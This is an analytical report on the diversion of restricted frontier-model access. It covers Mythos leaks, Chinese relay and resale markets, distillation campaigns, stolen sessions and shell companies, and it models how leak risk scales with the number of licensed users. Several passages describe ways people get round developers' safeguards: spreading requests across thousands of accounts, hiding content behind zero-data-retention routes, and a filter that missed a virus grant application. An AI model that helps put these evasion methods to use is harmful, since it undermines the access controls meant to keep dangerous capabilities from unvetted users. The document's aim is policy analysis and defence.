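Leaks of model outputs may be the hardest for a developer to detect. SenseTime, another Chinese lab, bought records of people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. The records came from third-party apps and routing services, which had logged their users' sessions and sold them. If a licensed user's software logged and sold Mythos sessions, a buyer could get the outputs without sending Anthropic a request. Anthropic's finding that nobody had tried to distil Mythos might not cover such a sale.

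### Did the number of licensed users matter?

Lindner thought the April leak was "bound to happen". Mythos had gone to only about 40 companies by his interviewer's count, but thousands of people at those companies probably had access, and he said each addition made a leak more likely. That may well be true in general, but it doesn't explain this leak well, because the group behind it seems to have gained access through a vendor that helped Anthropic develop its models, and the count of Glasswing partners did not include the vendor's staff.

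According to The Decoder, Bloomberg's source also said that the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models. If so, the route probably did not depend on Glasswing, and the same leak could have happened with ten partners or none. Lindner is still right to count people instead of companies, because the published number of partners left out the contractor's employee, who also had access.

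It is harder to tell whether the Chinese allegation is connected to Glasswing's expansion. The White House acted ten days after Anthropic announced the expansion, but Albergotti's source gave no date for the suspected access and no route linking it to a new partner. The access could have come before the expansion.

No leak has been disclosed since October, when far more people became eligible for Mythos, but this is weak evidence that none has occurred. The April leak became public only because somebody who knew about it went to a journalist with proof. A group that kept quiet might have remained unknown to the public, and perhaps to Anthropic.

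One well-supported leak is too few to estimate a rate. If leaks happen independently, a single leak is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with an expected number anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 over the same period. We would need dated leaks from both periods to learn whether 200 partners leak more often than 50. So far there is one dated leak, from the first period, and one undated allegation.

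## How do intermediaries and resellers carry access to people who were never vetted?

An intermediary sends other people's requests to a model under its own account, so the developer may vet the intermediary and never learn who those people are. Most business software with a built-in model works this way, usually lawfully and harmlessly. Resellers, many of them in China, use the same arrangement to sell access to Claude and other American models to people the developers would turn away. Nearly all the evidence on resale concerns ordinary commercial models, and only some of it applies to restricted ones.

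### What the developer sees at each link

When a programmer buys access directly from Anthropic, the company has an account, a payment method, an internet address and usually the requests. Each intermediary removes some of this information. Suppose a hospital receptionist uses scheduling software with a model built in. She asks about Tuesday's appointments, the software adds its own instructions, and a cloud platform passes the result to the model. The hospital knows her name, the software company knows the hospital, and the cloud platform knows the software company. The developer may see only the question and that it came from a customer of the cloud platform.

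An aggregator such as OpenRouter gives customers a single account for many developers' models. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, writes that legitimate aggregators charge standard rates under transparent enterprise agreements. A developer that notices suspicious activity therefore at least knows whom to ask. With a contractor, the developer may have a name for every seat, but it can't tell whether the named person is the one using it.

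An intermediary can also hide its product's purpose. In April 2026, Anthropic found that a studio in China had built more than 20 dating apps in which Claude played thousands of invented people. Over two weeks, these personas talked with at least 25,000 users, although the studio advertised the service as fully human. Its instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and neither the deception nor the payments were visible in any single conversation. The studio got its access through resellers, so there were two intermediaries between Anthropic and the people reading Claude's messages.

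A provider can sometimes learn more about the end user from the requests than from the account. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude. One of those customers was working with data from an agency tied to Russia's defence ministry, and the requests contained working credentials for a government database. Anthropic could work this out only from the text of the requests, and under zero data retention that text isn't available either. The platform for virologists that Anthropic banned in May had used a service with zero data retention to hide its content, and after the ban its users kept reaching Claude through partners with the same exemption.

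### Why a relay looks like one customer

A relay is a service that forwards strangers' requests to a model through accounts that it controls. Chinese developers call it a transfer station. The buyer pays the relay and points their software at its server instead of Anthropic's. The relay forwards each request through one of its own accounts and sends back the answer. Anthropic sees that account and the address of an overseas server, and not the person in China, as 안 (2026), in *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, explains. (The author of this Korean column discloses a business partnership with MiniMax, one of the labs that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude.)

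Anthropic investigated an account that had written a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus. It found that the account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them had drafted the whole application in about an hour. Anthropic's filters let it through because the work was dual-use and focused on weakening the virus. Anyone judging the account by its overall history would have seen all the customers' work combined, and could easily have missed the application.

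A relay can also spread one customer's requests over many accounts. When Moonshot secretly answered its customers with Claude, it divided almost 300,000 requests among 5,380 accounts over ten days, an average of fewer than six per account per day. Alibaba's campaign involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, and Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

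The number of accounts is therefore a poor measure of the number of people using them. Relaying access also makes revocation less useful. Banning the orthopoxvirus relay's account would interrupt a dozen customers at once, but it wouldn't identify any of them, and they could all move to another relay.

### 24,000 fraudulent accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives the best-known figures. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude and training their own models on them. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. The average was roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach through ordinary use.

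Anthropic wrote that the labs bought access from commercial relays, which spread their accounts across Anthropic's own service and third-party cloud platforms. One relay network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

These are Anthropic's own findings, and it used them in the same post to argue for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. But Anthropic also has the logs, and it said it had matched the accounts to the labs with high confidence using internet addresses and request metadata. It also said that, in some cases, other companies had seen the same actors.

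Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House both mistake the relays for something a few Chinese labs designed to copy models. In Qian's account, most buyers are students, professors, hobbyists and working programmers who want a better coding tool. Anthropic did say that the relays were commercial and had other customers, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Qian's point still matters for policy, because even if every Chinese lab stopped copying Claude, programmers would still want it and the relays would stay in business.

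### Who does what in the resale market

The resale trade is large, but nobody has counted it well. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building in Beijing where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sell access to American models. 안, retelling the same report, gives a rough estimate of thousands to tens of thousands of resellers in China.

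Qian describes a chain in which hardly anyone runs more than one or two links. At the top, account merchants register or acquire accounts in bulk, while other suppliers provide foreign phone numbers, payment cards and sometimes people who will pass an identity check. The relay in the middle takes payments, forwards requests and keeps enough accounts working. Its customers include individual developers, companies, app makers, and smaller resellers who buy wholesale and sell to the public. 안 adds that replacing blocked accounts within 24 hours is a separate business. If an AI developer shuts down one relay, another can replace it, because the merchants still have accounts to sell and the customers still want access.

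Some resellers have set up shell companies in the US, the Middle East and Southeast Asia to sign enterprise contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud business, according to DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage*, which relays reporting by The Information. The article doesn't specify how many. A shell company is harder to recognise than a false name, because the company exists and can sign a contract. MiniMax's hidden reseller, which Anthropic exposed in September, also operated through a shell company. It offered only models from Anthropic and OpenAI, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic inferred that the reseller's purpose was to collect users' exchanges with American models.

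### How access can cost a tenth of the official price

Qian found that relays in China usually charge one yuan for a dollar's worth of Claude tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. That is 70–90% below the official price. A relay that paid the official price would lose money on every request, so it has to get access for less or earn something besides the fee.

Resellers can get cheap access through free credits. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes how Poison Claude pooled cloud accounts that came with $100 of introductory credit and charged customers 5–15% of the official price. A configuration mistake revealed that nearly all of its roughly 880 users were active. Ecomagent, a similar service, credited its low prices to money that technology companies give to startups. Sample output in its documentation had a feature suggesting it came from Google's cloud, but the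 answers Okta received when testing the service lacked that feature. Ecomagent may have changed supplier, or its description may never have been accurate.

Relays also split subscriptions. 안 reports that dozens of people may share a single $200-a-month Claude plan. Each person gets part of the hourly allowance, and the relay sells capacity that one subscriber would have left unused.

Stealing access is even cheaper. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined data that malware had collected from 5,871 computers and criminals had released for free in August. The data contained 561 login sessions for Anthropic, 164 of them unexpired, and 24 working API keys for other AI services. Okta concluded that most of the machines held AI-related sessions, but this is mainly because it counted Google logins, which also open a person's email. The Anthropic sessions came from 404 machines,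 or about 7%. Okta cites one victim organisation with a bill of nearly $1 million and a software architect who owed $25,000.

A relay may also make money from its customers' conversations, because it can store everything that passes through it. IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* noted that Qian's research had not confirmed systematic collection or sale. Anthropic later found that SenseTime had bought such records, which confirmed that some intermediaries sell them but did not show that most relays depend on the income.

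### Criminal buyers

People buy from relays to get lower prices, access from a blocked country or some anonymity, and the same service can provide all three. The anonymity may be incidental for a student in Beijing but could be the main attraction for a criminal.

The security company Bitsight studied thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans*, one seller offered a hacking tool called MONST3R-AI that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google API keys, so the owner of the key pays for the attack. The seller claimed the tool had produced 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight could not verify this. Bitsight expects thieves to start selling keys specifically to run such tools.

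Bitsight also found that skilled criminals were turning to open-weight models, which they can run on rented servers where no developer keeps logs or closes accounts. One reseller, CloseRouter, sold access to the open-weight model GLM for less than 5% of the official price. Anyone can legally run a copy of GLM, so a very low price doesn't prove that a seller has stolen or diverted anything. Forum posts show what criminals talk about, which may differ from what they buy.

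Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has since linked resold access to real attacks. In November it reported a marked rise since September in attacks using agent frameworks, programs that direct AI agents through the steps of an intrusion. The agency said attackers combine these frameworks with cheap open models or with model access from illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* adds that the attacks mostly exploit easy targets such as leaked passwords and badly configured systems. Attackers don't need a restricted model for that. Because they may be using open models rather than resold access, the rise in attacks doesn't show how much resale grew.

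### Some buyers get a different model

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany tested whether resellers deliver what they sell. They studied "shadow APIs", services that sell indirect access to official models, bypass regional limits and do not disclose their route to the developer. They started from 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. Of these, 92 used language models through an API, and 21 of those used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for these services' addresses, followed the results to new services, and repeated the search until they found no more. In total, they found 17 services and 187 academic papers that used them.

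They tested three popular services in depth, checking the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each, for 24 combinations. A fingerprint test sends a model chosen questions and compares its answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations failed this test, and another three differed substantially from the official version. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of the questions correctly through the official service and about 37% through the shadow APIs. The substitutes' harmfulness scores also varied, from slightly below the official model's to nearly double.

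Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off* says that the researchers audited all 17 services, but they ran these tests on only three and warn against applying the results to the other 14. They also didn't test Claude. Fingerprints can be wrong, so a failed test is good evidence of substitution but not proof. Even so, substitution is clearly common enough to affect any estimate of diversion. The number of people who pay a relay for a frontier model may be higher than the number who use one, since some buyers may be victims of fraud.

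The services would be hard to hold accountable. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17, and four had shut down by the time the researchers wrote up their results. Most used free software that anyone can install to share access to many models, so a new service is easy to start.

This objection doesn't apply to developers' counts from their own logs. The 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba did reach Claude, regardless of what Alibaba paid for them. A developer's count can still understate diversion because it includes only what the developer recognised, whereas counts of sellers, adverts and customers can overstate it.

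### What carries over to restricted models

Much of the ordinary market depends on accounts being easy to replace. A relay with 20,000 accounts loses 1% of its capacity when 200 of them are closed. Someone selling access through a single Red Team login would lose the whole business when Anthropic closed it. They would need another approval to start again, and free credits and disposable email addresses wouldn't help much in getting one. So the operator of a relay for a restricted model would probably keep it small and be wary of strangers, and would have good reason not to advertise.

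Resale prices would also be different. Ordinary relays have to undercut the developer, at least for buyers who could sign up themselves. A buyer who can't get approval has no official price to compare with, so a reseller of a restricted model could charge more than the developer does. Even a licensed user who pays full price could therefore profit from reselling access, a temptation that hardly exists in the ordinary market. For a bank, the extra income would be trivial next to the risk of losing its licence, but a struggling two-person consultancy might take that risk.

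The orthopoxvirus relay served more than a dozen customers through one account, and a vetted account could hide them just as well if its owner cooperated or didn't notice. Malware on a licensed user's laptop could also divert access by copying a session after the user has logged in. Okta warns that phishing-resistant logins do not stop this kind of theft. Restricting an account to known internet addresses, as OpenAI requires for API use of GPT-6 Cyber, would block most thieves who copy a session.

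It is less clear whether shell companies could get resellers through the checks for restricted access. Resellers can use them to pass the checks for an ordinary enterprise contract, but those don't require a record of security work. To pass checks that do, a reseller might have to build a record over a year or more, or buy a small firm that already had one. That could be worthwhile for an intelligence service, but probably not for someone selling discounted tokens to students.

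Demand should also be narrower, since most relay customers want help with everyday programming, which the public models provide. Criminals who can break in with leaked passwords and an open-weight model don't need Mythos either. The likely buyers need something only the restricted model will do. There may be few of them, but they are the people the restrictions are meant to stop.

In biology, Anthropic has concluded from its cases that filters can't reliably determine a researcher's intent, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. A relay inside such a programme would be especially harmful, because the developer would have loosened its filters based on the identity of someone other than the actual user.

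## Why would more licensed users mean more diversion?

Any licensed user might lend, sell or lose control of their access to a restricted model, so diversion should rise as a programme admits more users, unless the average user becomes safer. If each new user adds as much risk as the last, diversion grows in proportion to the number of users. It could also grow faster or slower, and a simple probability model helps to separate the reasons.

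### The basic model

Suppose a programme has n licensed users, and each has the same chance p of leaking access in a given year, independently of the others. Each user has a 1 − p chance of not leaking, so the chance that none of them leaks is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The expected number of leaks, meaning the average over many such years, is np.

With an illustrative p of 0.5%, a user would leak once every 200 years on average, and the model gives these results:

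| Licensed users | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Expected leaks in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 0.25 |
| 120 | 45% | 0.6 |
| 200 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 50 |

The rows for 50 and 200 users match Project Glasswing before and after its June expansion. Between those two points, Anthropic planned to expand to 120 users, but the White House opposed the plan partly because of possible misuse, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The last row is hypothetical but plausible, given OpenAI's plan to admit thousands of individuals.

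The chance of at least one leak becomes less informative as a programme grows. Between 200 and 10,000 users, it rises from 63% to near certainty, while the expected number of leaks rises fiftyfold. Someone who tracked only the chance of a leak would think most of the damage was done by the time the programme had a few hundred users.

The results also depend on what n counts. The hypothetical security firm described earlier had one licence and 45 access points. If the 0.5% applied to each access point instead of each firm, that firm would have a 20% chance of a leak each year, and the expected number of leaks across 200 such firms would be 45 a year instead of one.

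### Nobody has measured p

The 0.5% is only an example, and no developer has published the data needed to estimate the real figure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) builds a quantitative model of cyber risk from AI. Its evidence is strongest for the total harm from cyberattacks and weakest for the effectiveness of conditions on an AI model's release.

The April leak of Claude Mythos Preview is weak evidence on whether more licensed users mean more diversion, because it is only one case and apparently came through a vendor that wasn't counted as a partner.

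Biosafety researchers have used the same formula with better records. In *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, Klotz and Sylvester (2014) estimated how likely a dangerous flu virus was to escape from at least one of several laboratories. They found four undetected or unreported infections of laboratory workers in 2,044 laboratory-years of US records, which gives a p of 0.2%. For ten laboratories over ten years, that gave an 18% chance of at least one escape. They considered 0.2% too low, because the records covered three classes of laboratory and all four infections happened in one of them.

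They also tried a p of 2.4%, which raised the 18% to 91%. The 2.4% came from the first official risk assessment for a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas, which put the chance of an escape at about 70% over 50 years. The Department of Homeland Security later cut that 50-year estimate to 0.11%, which lowered the estimated yearly risk roughly a thousandfold. A National Research Council committee objected that the department had relied on unsupported estimates of human error and mishandled how failures depend on one another.

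Experts can also reach different estimates from the same data. *Gain-of-Function Research* reports that Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic per laboratory-year. The virologist Ron Fouchier used their data, adjusted for the special precautions in his own laboratory, and estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years. An AI developer could make a similar adjustment for its own login rules, and outsiders could not easily check it.

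### A precedent from conspiracy theories

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a similar model to ask how long a large conspiracy could stay secret. Each conspirator has a small yearly chance p of exposing the secret, on purpose or by accident, and one exposure is enough to end it. He estimated p from three real scandals, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it was. His estimate was about four in a million for the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, which involved up to 30,000 people over six years. It was some 60 times higher for a scandal over forensic tests at the FBI, which involved about 500 people over six years.

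Even with the lowest p, the risk of exposure depends heavily on the size of the group. About 2,500 people can keep a secret for five years with a 5% risk of exposure, but only half as many can keep it for ten years at the same risk. Grimes concluded that conspiracies last because few people know about them, not because those people are unusually discreet.

Grimes had put a changing number of conspirators into an equation that works only for a constant number, an error that anyone modelling an access programme could repeat. In a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that some of his curves for the chance of exposure fell over time, even though an exposed secret cannot become secret again. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed this by adding up the risk over the whole period. His main conclusions stood because they assumed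 a constant number. For a programme that grows steadily from 50 to 200 users during a year, the corrected method uses the average of 125 and gives a 47% chance of a leak at a p of 0.5%. The uncorrected method would use the final 200 and give 63%.

Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, made the more basic objection that three cases are too few, the headcounts are guesses (PRISM's 30,000 is the agency's entire staff), and Grimes had no data on secrets that people kept. Leaving out the successful conspiracies probably makes p too high. For diversion, p would instead be too low, because the missing cases are leaks that nobody discovered.

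Even after the correction, Grimes's formula is also wrong for large programmes. He uses 1 − (1 − p)^n instead of np as the yearly rate of leaks, so the rate can never exceed one. For 10,000 users and a p of 0.5%, his formula gives one leak a year instead of 50. It also makes the answer depend on the unit of time. When the rate is yearly, as in his 2016 paper, no conspiracy of any size can reach a 95% chance of exposure in less than three years. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) calculated by the week with nearly the same p, and found that a plot involving the staff of the big drug companies would reach 95% in 45 weeks. His idea still applies to tiered access, but his p and his rate formula don't.

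Licensed users who mean well can leak access too. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can act alone, for example by publishing a dangerous discovery, and each does so only if they believe it will do good. Here p is the chance that one member mistakes a harmful act for a good one. In the paper's example, where the act is moderately harmful and errors of judgment are random, four people are enough for about a 50% chance that somebody acts. A licensed user who lends a login to an unlicensed hospital during an attack might be making this kind of judgment. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members should become more cautious as the group grows, which would lower p, but this only works if they know how many others face the same choice.

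### Users differ, and the next ones may be riskier or safer

Real licensed users don't all have the same p. If 190 of a programme's 200 users each have a yearly chance of 0.1% and the other ten each have 8.1%, the average is still 0.5% and the expected number of leaks is still one a year, but the ten higher-risk users account for about four-fifths of the risk. Adding another 190 lower-risk users would add about 0.2 expected leaks a year, compared with about 0.8 for another ten higher-risk users. To forecast the effect of growth, a developer therefore needs to know who is joining as well as how many.

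Later entrants are not necessarily riskier than the first partners. Those partners were large companies with professional security teams, while a freelancer has only a laptop, but a large company also has many more people who can make a mistake. Suppose each seat at a bank has a 0.01% chance of a leak per year. A bank with 500 seats would average 0.05 leaks a year. A freelancer with one seat who was five times as likely to leak would average only 0.0005, so it would take a hundred such freelancers to equal the bank.

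Those rates are invented, and a freelancer might be far more than five times as risky, especially if some applicants are impostors. Banks are also unlikely to sell access. Still, a programme that grew by admitting individuals could add thousands of licences with a less than proportional increase in diversion.

Leaks also differ in what they give away. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside evaluators who can retrain a model and examine its safety filters would learn how to get around those filters. If that knowledge leaked, it could help people attack the versions of the model that everyone uses. One such leak could do more harm than dozens of borrowed logins, so counting all leaks equally could make a programme with a few deeply trusted users look safer than it is.

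### Failures that many users share

In the basic model, leaks are independent, but a single failure at a supplier can expose many licensed users at once. Third parties were involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 data, up from 30% a year earlier, according to Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026). The figure covers breaches of all kinds, not specifically those involving restricted models, but there is no obvious reason licensed users would be exempt.

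Suppose half of each user's 0.5% annual risk comes from a vendor that all 200 users share. Each user then has a 0.25% chance of leaking through its own fault, and the vendor has a 0.25% chance of a failure that exposes every client. On average, one user a year still suffers a leak, but the chance of any leak falls from 63% to about 40%, because half of the expected leaks now come from rare vendor failures that affect all 200 users at once. Such a failure would happen about once in 400 years, and if there were 10,000 users, it would expose all of them.

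A long period without incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety when users share a vendor. The risk to the vendor may also rise as the programme grows, since a thief has more reason to attack a company that holds keys for 10,000 licensed users than one that holds keys for 200.

Other shared risks hardly depend on the number of users. Anthropic needs contractors to develop its models whether it has 50 partners or 5,000. If those contractors account for an expected 0.5 leaks a year, and each partner still has a p of 0.5%, quadrupling the number of partners from 50 to 200 only doubles the expected total, from 0.75 to 1.5 leaks a year, because the contractors' share stays the same.

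### When reviewers fall behind

Diversion could grow faster than the number of users if p rises as the programme expands. A team that reviews 20 applications a week can phone every referee, but if it receives 400 it might check only that the documents are in order. If growth to 10,000 users raised p from 0.5% to 1%, the expected number of leaks would be 100 a year instead of 50.

Selling access may become safer as more users do it, because a developer can investigate only so many accounts. *Traders, Cops and Robbers* (Anderson and Bandiera, 2003) describes this kind of "safety in numbers" in a formal model of illegal trade, in which a shipment is more likely to get through when more are moving. Suppose a developer can investigate ten suspicious accounts a month. It can investigate every seller if there are ten, but if there are 100, nine out of ten carry on, and other users who were tempted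 to sell see that the risk is small. More selling then lowers the risk further. Resale could therefore stay rare for a long time and then rise quickly to a much higher level, even though the programme's rules and the honesty of its users had barely changed.

This feedback applies to deliberate resale. Investigators' workload doesn't affect whether someone leaves a laptop on a train, although a slow response would give the finder more time to use it.

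Developers can also lower p as they grow. OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their login rules in 2026 while opening their programmes to more people, and a larger programme can better afford automated checks. If stricter logins halved p while the number of users doubled, the expected number of leaks would stay the same.

### Limits on thieves and buyers

Attackers have limited time, which could make diversion grow more slowly than the number of users. Suppose ten groups each attack 20 licensed users a year, and 2% of the attacks succeed. They would steal access four times a year whether the programme had 200 users or 10,000. The yearly risk to each user would fall from 2% to 0.04% because the same number of attacks would be spread over more users.

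But a larger programme gives thieves more targets to choose from. If they can tell which of the 10,000 users have poor security, more than 2% of their attacks will succeed. Automated tools would also let each group attack more users. And the limit applies only to theft, because users can lend or lose their logins without being attacked.

Demand for diverted access is also limited, because a criminal group that already has a working login gains little from a second one, and a single diverted account can serve many people through a relay. Most of the harm may therefore come from the first diverted account, with later ones mainly replacing it when the developer closes it.

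How useful those replacements are depends on how long leaks last. If each lasts 14 days, a programme with one leak a year has a live leak about 4% of the time. With 50 leaks a year at random dates, at least one is live about 85% of the time. A buyer who could always find the live leak would have access for about 14 days a year in the first case and 311 in the second, so 50 times as many leaks would give 22 times as much access. In practice, a buyer would miss some leaks and have less access than this, and the benefit of each extra source would diminish more slowly.

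### When one leak is enough

For some harms, a single leak is enough, because revoking a user's access doesn't take back a protocol for a dangerous virus that has already leaked. Publication is also hard to undo. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recounts that in 2011, after two laboratories had made H5N1 bird flu more contagious in mammals, a US advisory board recommended that journals not publish the papers.

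Adding users still increases the risk once a programme has more than about 1,000 of them, even though the chance of at least one leak barely changes. That chance seems to be the right measure for this kind of harm, but most leaks don't reach someone who wants a biological weapon, so each further leak adds to the chance that one will. The April group, for example, reportedly used Mythos to build websites.

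Suppose only one leak in 100 reaches a person who would seek a dangerous protocol and could get it. The yearly chance of such a leak per licensed user is then 0.005%, compared with 0.5% for a leak of any kind. With 200 users, the chance of at least one such leak is about 1% a year. With 10,000, it is about 39%. Because these harmful leaks are so rare, the chance of one keeps rising almost in proportion to the number of users long after the chance of at least one leak of any kind has reached nearly 100%.

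### Diverted access-time

Other harms grow for as long as the access lasts. A group that breaks into networks over several months needs a model to find new flaws, adapt its tools and respond to defenders. For such campaigns, a better measure is diverted access-time, the number of diversions multiplied by the average time before the developer or licensed user cuts them off.

If leaks last 14 days, 200 licensed users with a p of 0.5% produce 14 days of diverted access a year, and 10,000 produce 700 days. To keep the total from rising, the developer would have to cut off each leak fifty times as fast, however long leaks lasted originally. In this example, that means within about seven hours.

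The April group had Mythos for at least 14 days. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives the same figure for the median time that intruders spent inside a victim's network before discovery in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. Other security failures last much longer. Organisations took a median of 94 days to fix the exposure of passwords and keys found in code on GitHub, according to ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). ASIS International's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports IBM's finding that breaches took an average of 247 days to identify and contain. If each leak lasted 247 days, the programme with 10,000 users would have about 34 live leaks at any moment.

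The average matters more than the median because a few long leaks can make up most of the total. Nine leaks of five days and one of 240 days add up to 285 days, although the median is only five. Mandiant found that, among intruders, espionage groups and insiders tried hardest to stay hidden for a long time. If the same holds for restricted models, a developer could respond faster to ordinary leaks and still hardly reduce the access of its most dangerous opponents.

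Faster detection can reduce harm even when it prevents no leaks. Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, simulated what happens after one laboratory worker catches a virus resembling the original COVID-19 strain. Without routine testing, 42% of the simulations ended in an outbreak of at least 50 people. Weekly tests that caught 80% of infections at their peak, followed by isolation a day later, reduced that share to 20%. Tests that caught 50%, followed by isolation two days later, reduced it to 30%.

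Access to a model is different because much of its value may come in the first few hours. Mythos, for example, produced exploits overnight for Anthropic's engineers. Fifty strangers with seven hours each could collect 50 sets of exploits, while one stranger with 14 days might collect several sets and then run out of uses for them. The total access time is about the same, but the fifty strangers could easily do more harm. An intruder who runs many copies of the model at once can also do more in an hour, so developers should measure how much the intruder used the model as well as how long the access lasted.

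### What would show how diversion grows

The most useful evidence would be a dated list of leaks, along with the number of licensed users and access points over the same period. Dividing the leaks in each period by the user-years gives a rate. If that rate stays the same as the programme grows, diversion is growing in proportion to the number of users. If it rises, diversion is growing faster than the number of users, and if it falls, more slowly.

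Telling these apart would take many leaks. Suppose a developer found 10 leaks in one period and 20 in another with the same number of user-years. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten. At one leak a year, a programme of 200 users would need decades to collect that much data, so developers would probably have to pool their records.

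The developer would also have to search equally hard for diversion in both periods, or better detection would look like more diversion. It could check this by hiring people to secretly share test accounts and recording how many of the accounts its staff found, and how quickly.

Details of each leak would help explain a change in the rate. If reviewers are falling behind, leaks should be more common among users admitted in busy months than among similar users admitted in quiet ones, and cutting off access should take longer as cases pile up. If thieves' time limits the number of thefts, thefts should stay roughly level while accidental leaks rise with the number of users. Several users losing access on the same day would suggest that they share a vendor.

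Resale prices could show whether sellers are running out of buyers. If new sources appear, the price of genuine access falls sharply, and sellers struggle to find customers, further leaks are probably adding little unauthorized use. Investigators would first need to make test purchases to check that the accounts are real, because a large supply of fake Mythos accounts could also push the price down.

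## Did diversion rise with the number of licence holders in older regimes?

Older licensing regimes have much longer records of diversion than AI developers, and these give little support to the idea that diversion simply follows the number of licence holders. When the United States cut its federal gun licences by almost two-thirds in the 1990s, the dealers who left had supplied only about a third of the guns traced by police. When it let many more clinicians prescribe an addiction medicine in 2023, prescribing hardly changed, so there was little extra medicine to divert. Microsoft, which warns security firms about software flaws before it fixes them, traced a 2012 leak to a single one of these firms. The gun records also show that a few licensees can account for much of the diversion, though less than the most quoted figure suggests.

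### US gun dealers: fewer licences, similar sales

Until 1993, almost anyone in the US aged 21 or over could become a licensed gun dealer for $10 a year. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) had to approve, within 45 days, any applicant who had premises and could legally own a gun. ATF's *Commerce in Firearms in the United States* (2000) explains that people wanted licences because they could then buy guns from other states, sometimes at wholesale prices. ATF estimated in 1993 that 46% of dealers did no business. Some licence holders bought large quantities of guns, sold them without keeping records, and disappeared.

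In 1993, Congress raised the fee for a federal gun dealer's licence to $200 for the first three years. From 1994, applicants also had to supply photographs and fingerprints and certify that their business complied with state and local law. The number of federal licence holders fell 63%, from 284,117 in 1992 to 103,942 in 1999, counting manufacturers and collectors as well as dealers. In San Francisco, it fell from 155 to 10 in three years.

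Koper (2002), in *Federal Legislation and Gun Markets*, examined whether the dealers who left had been supplying criminals. For each dealer active in the summer of 1994, he counted how often ATF had traced a gun to them since 1990. In a trace, ATF takes a gun that police have recovered and follows its path from the maker to the shop that first sold it and, if possible, to the first buyer. The dealers who left had supplied about a third of the traced guns.

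That share is substantial, but smaller than we would expect from the number of dealers who left. Between 1994 and 1997, the total number of licences fell by 57%. If retail dealers left at the same rate, the average dealer who stayed had supplied more than two and a half times as many traced guns as the average dealer who left.

Koper could not establish whether a gun from a departing dealer was more likely to be used in a crime, and these guns did not reach criminals any faster than others. The US National Academies' *Interventions Aimed at Illegal Firearm Acquisition* adds that his trace data came from 1990 to 1995, before most big cities traced guns comprehensively, so they don't represent all the guns police recovered.

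Gun crime fell sharply in the same years, and Koper thought the loss of these dealers might have contributed. But the Brady Act, which made dealers run background checks on handgun buyers, also took effect in 1994. According to ATF, Americans bought about as many new guns in the late 1990s as in the 1980s, so the remaining dealers probably took over much of the trade. Similarly, if an AI developer halved the number of licensed firms and the remaining firms hired everyone who had lost access, just as many people would have access as before.

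### When buyers find another source

Closing one source of guns reduces diversion only if buyers can't easily find another. The National Academies report that traffickers brought many guns into Chicago from Mississippi and nearby states until the Brady Act's modest increase in regulation shut down that route. But the share of Chicago homicides committed with guns did not fall, and more of the handguns used in crimes came from dealers in Illinois.

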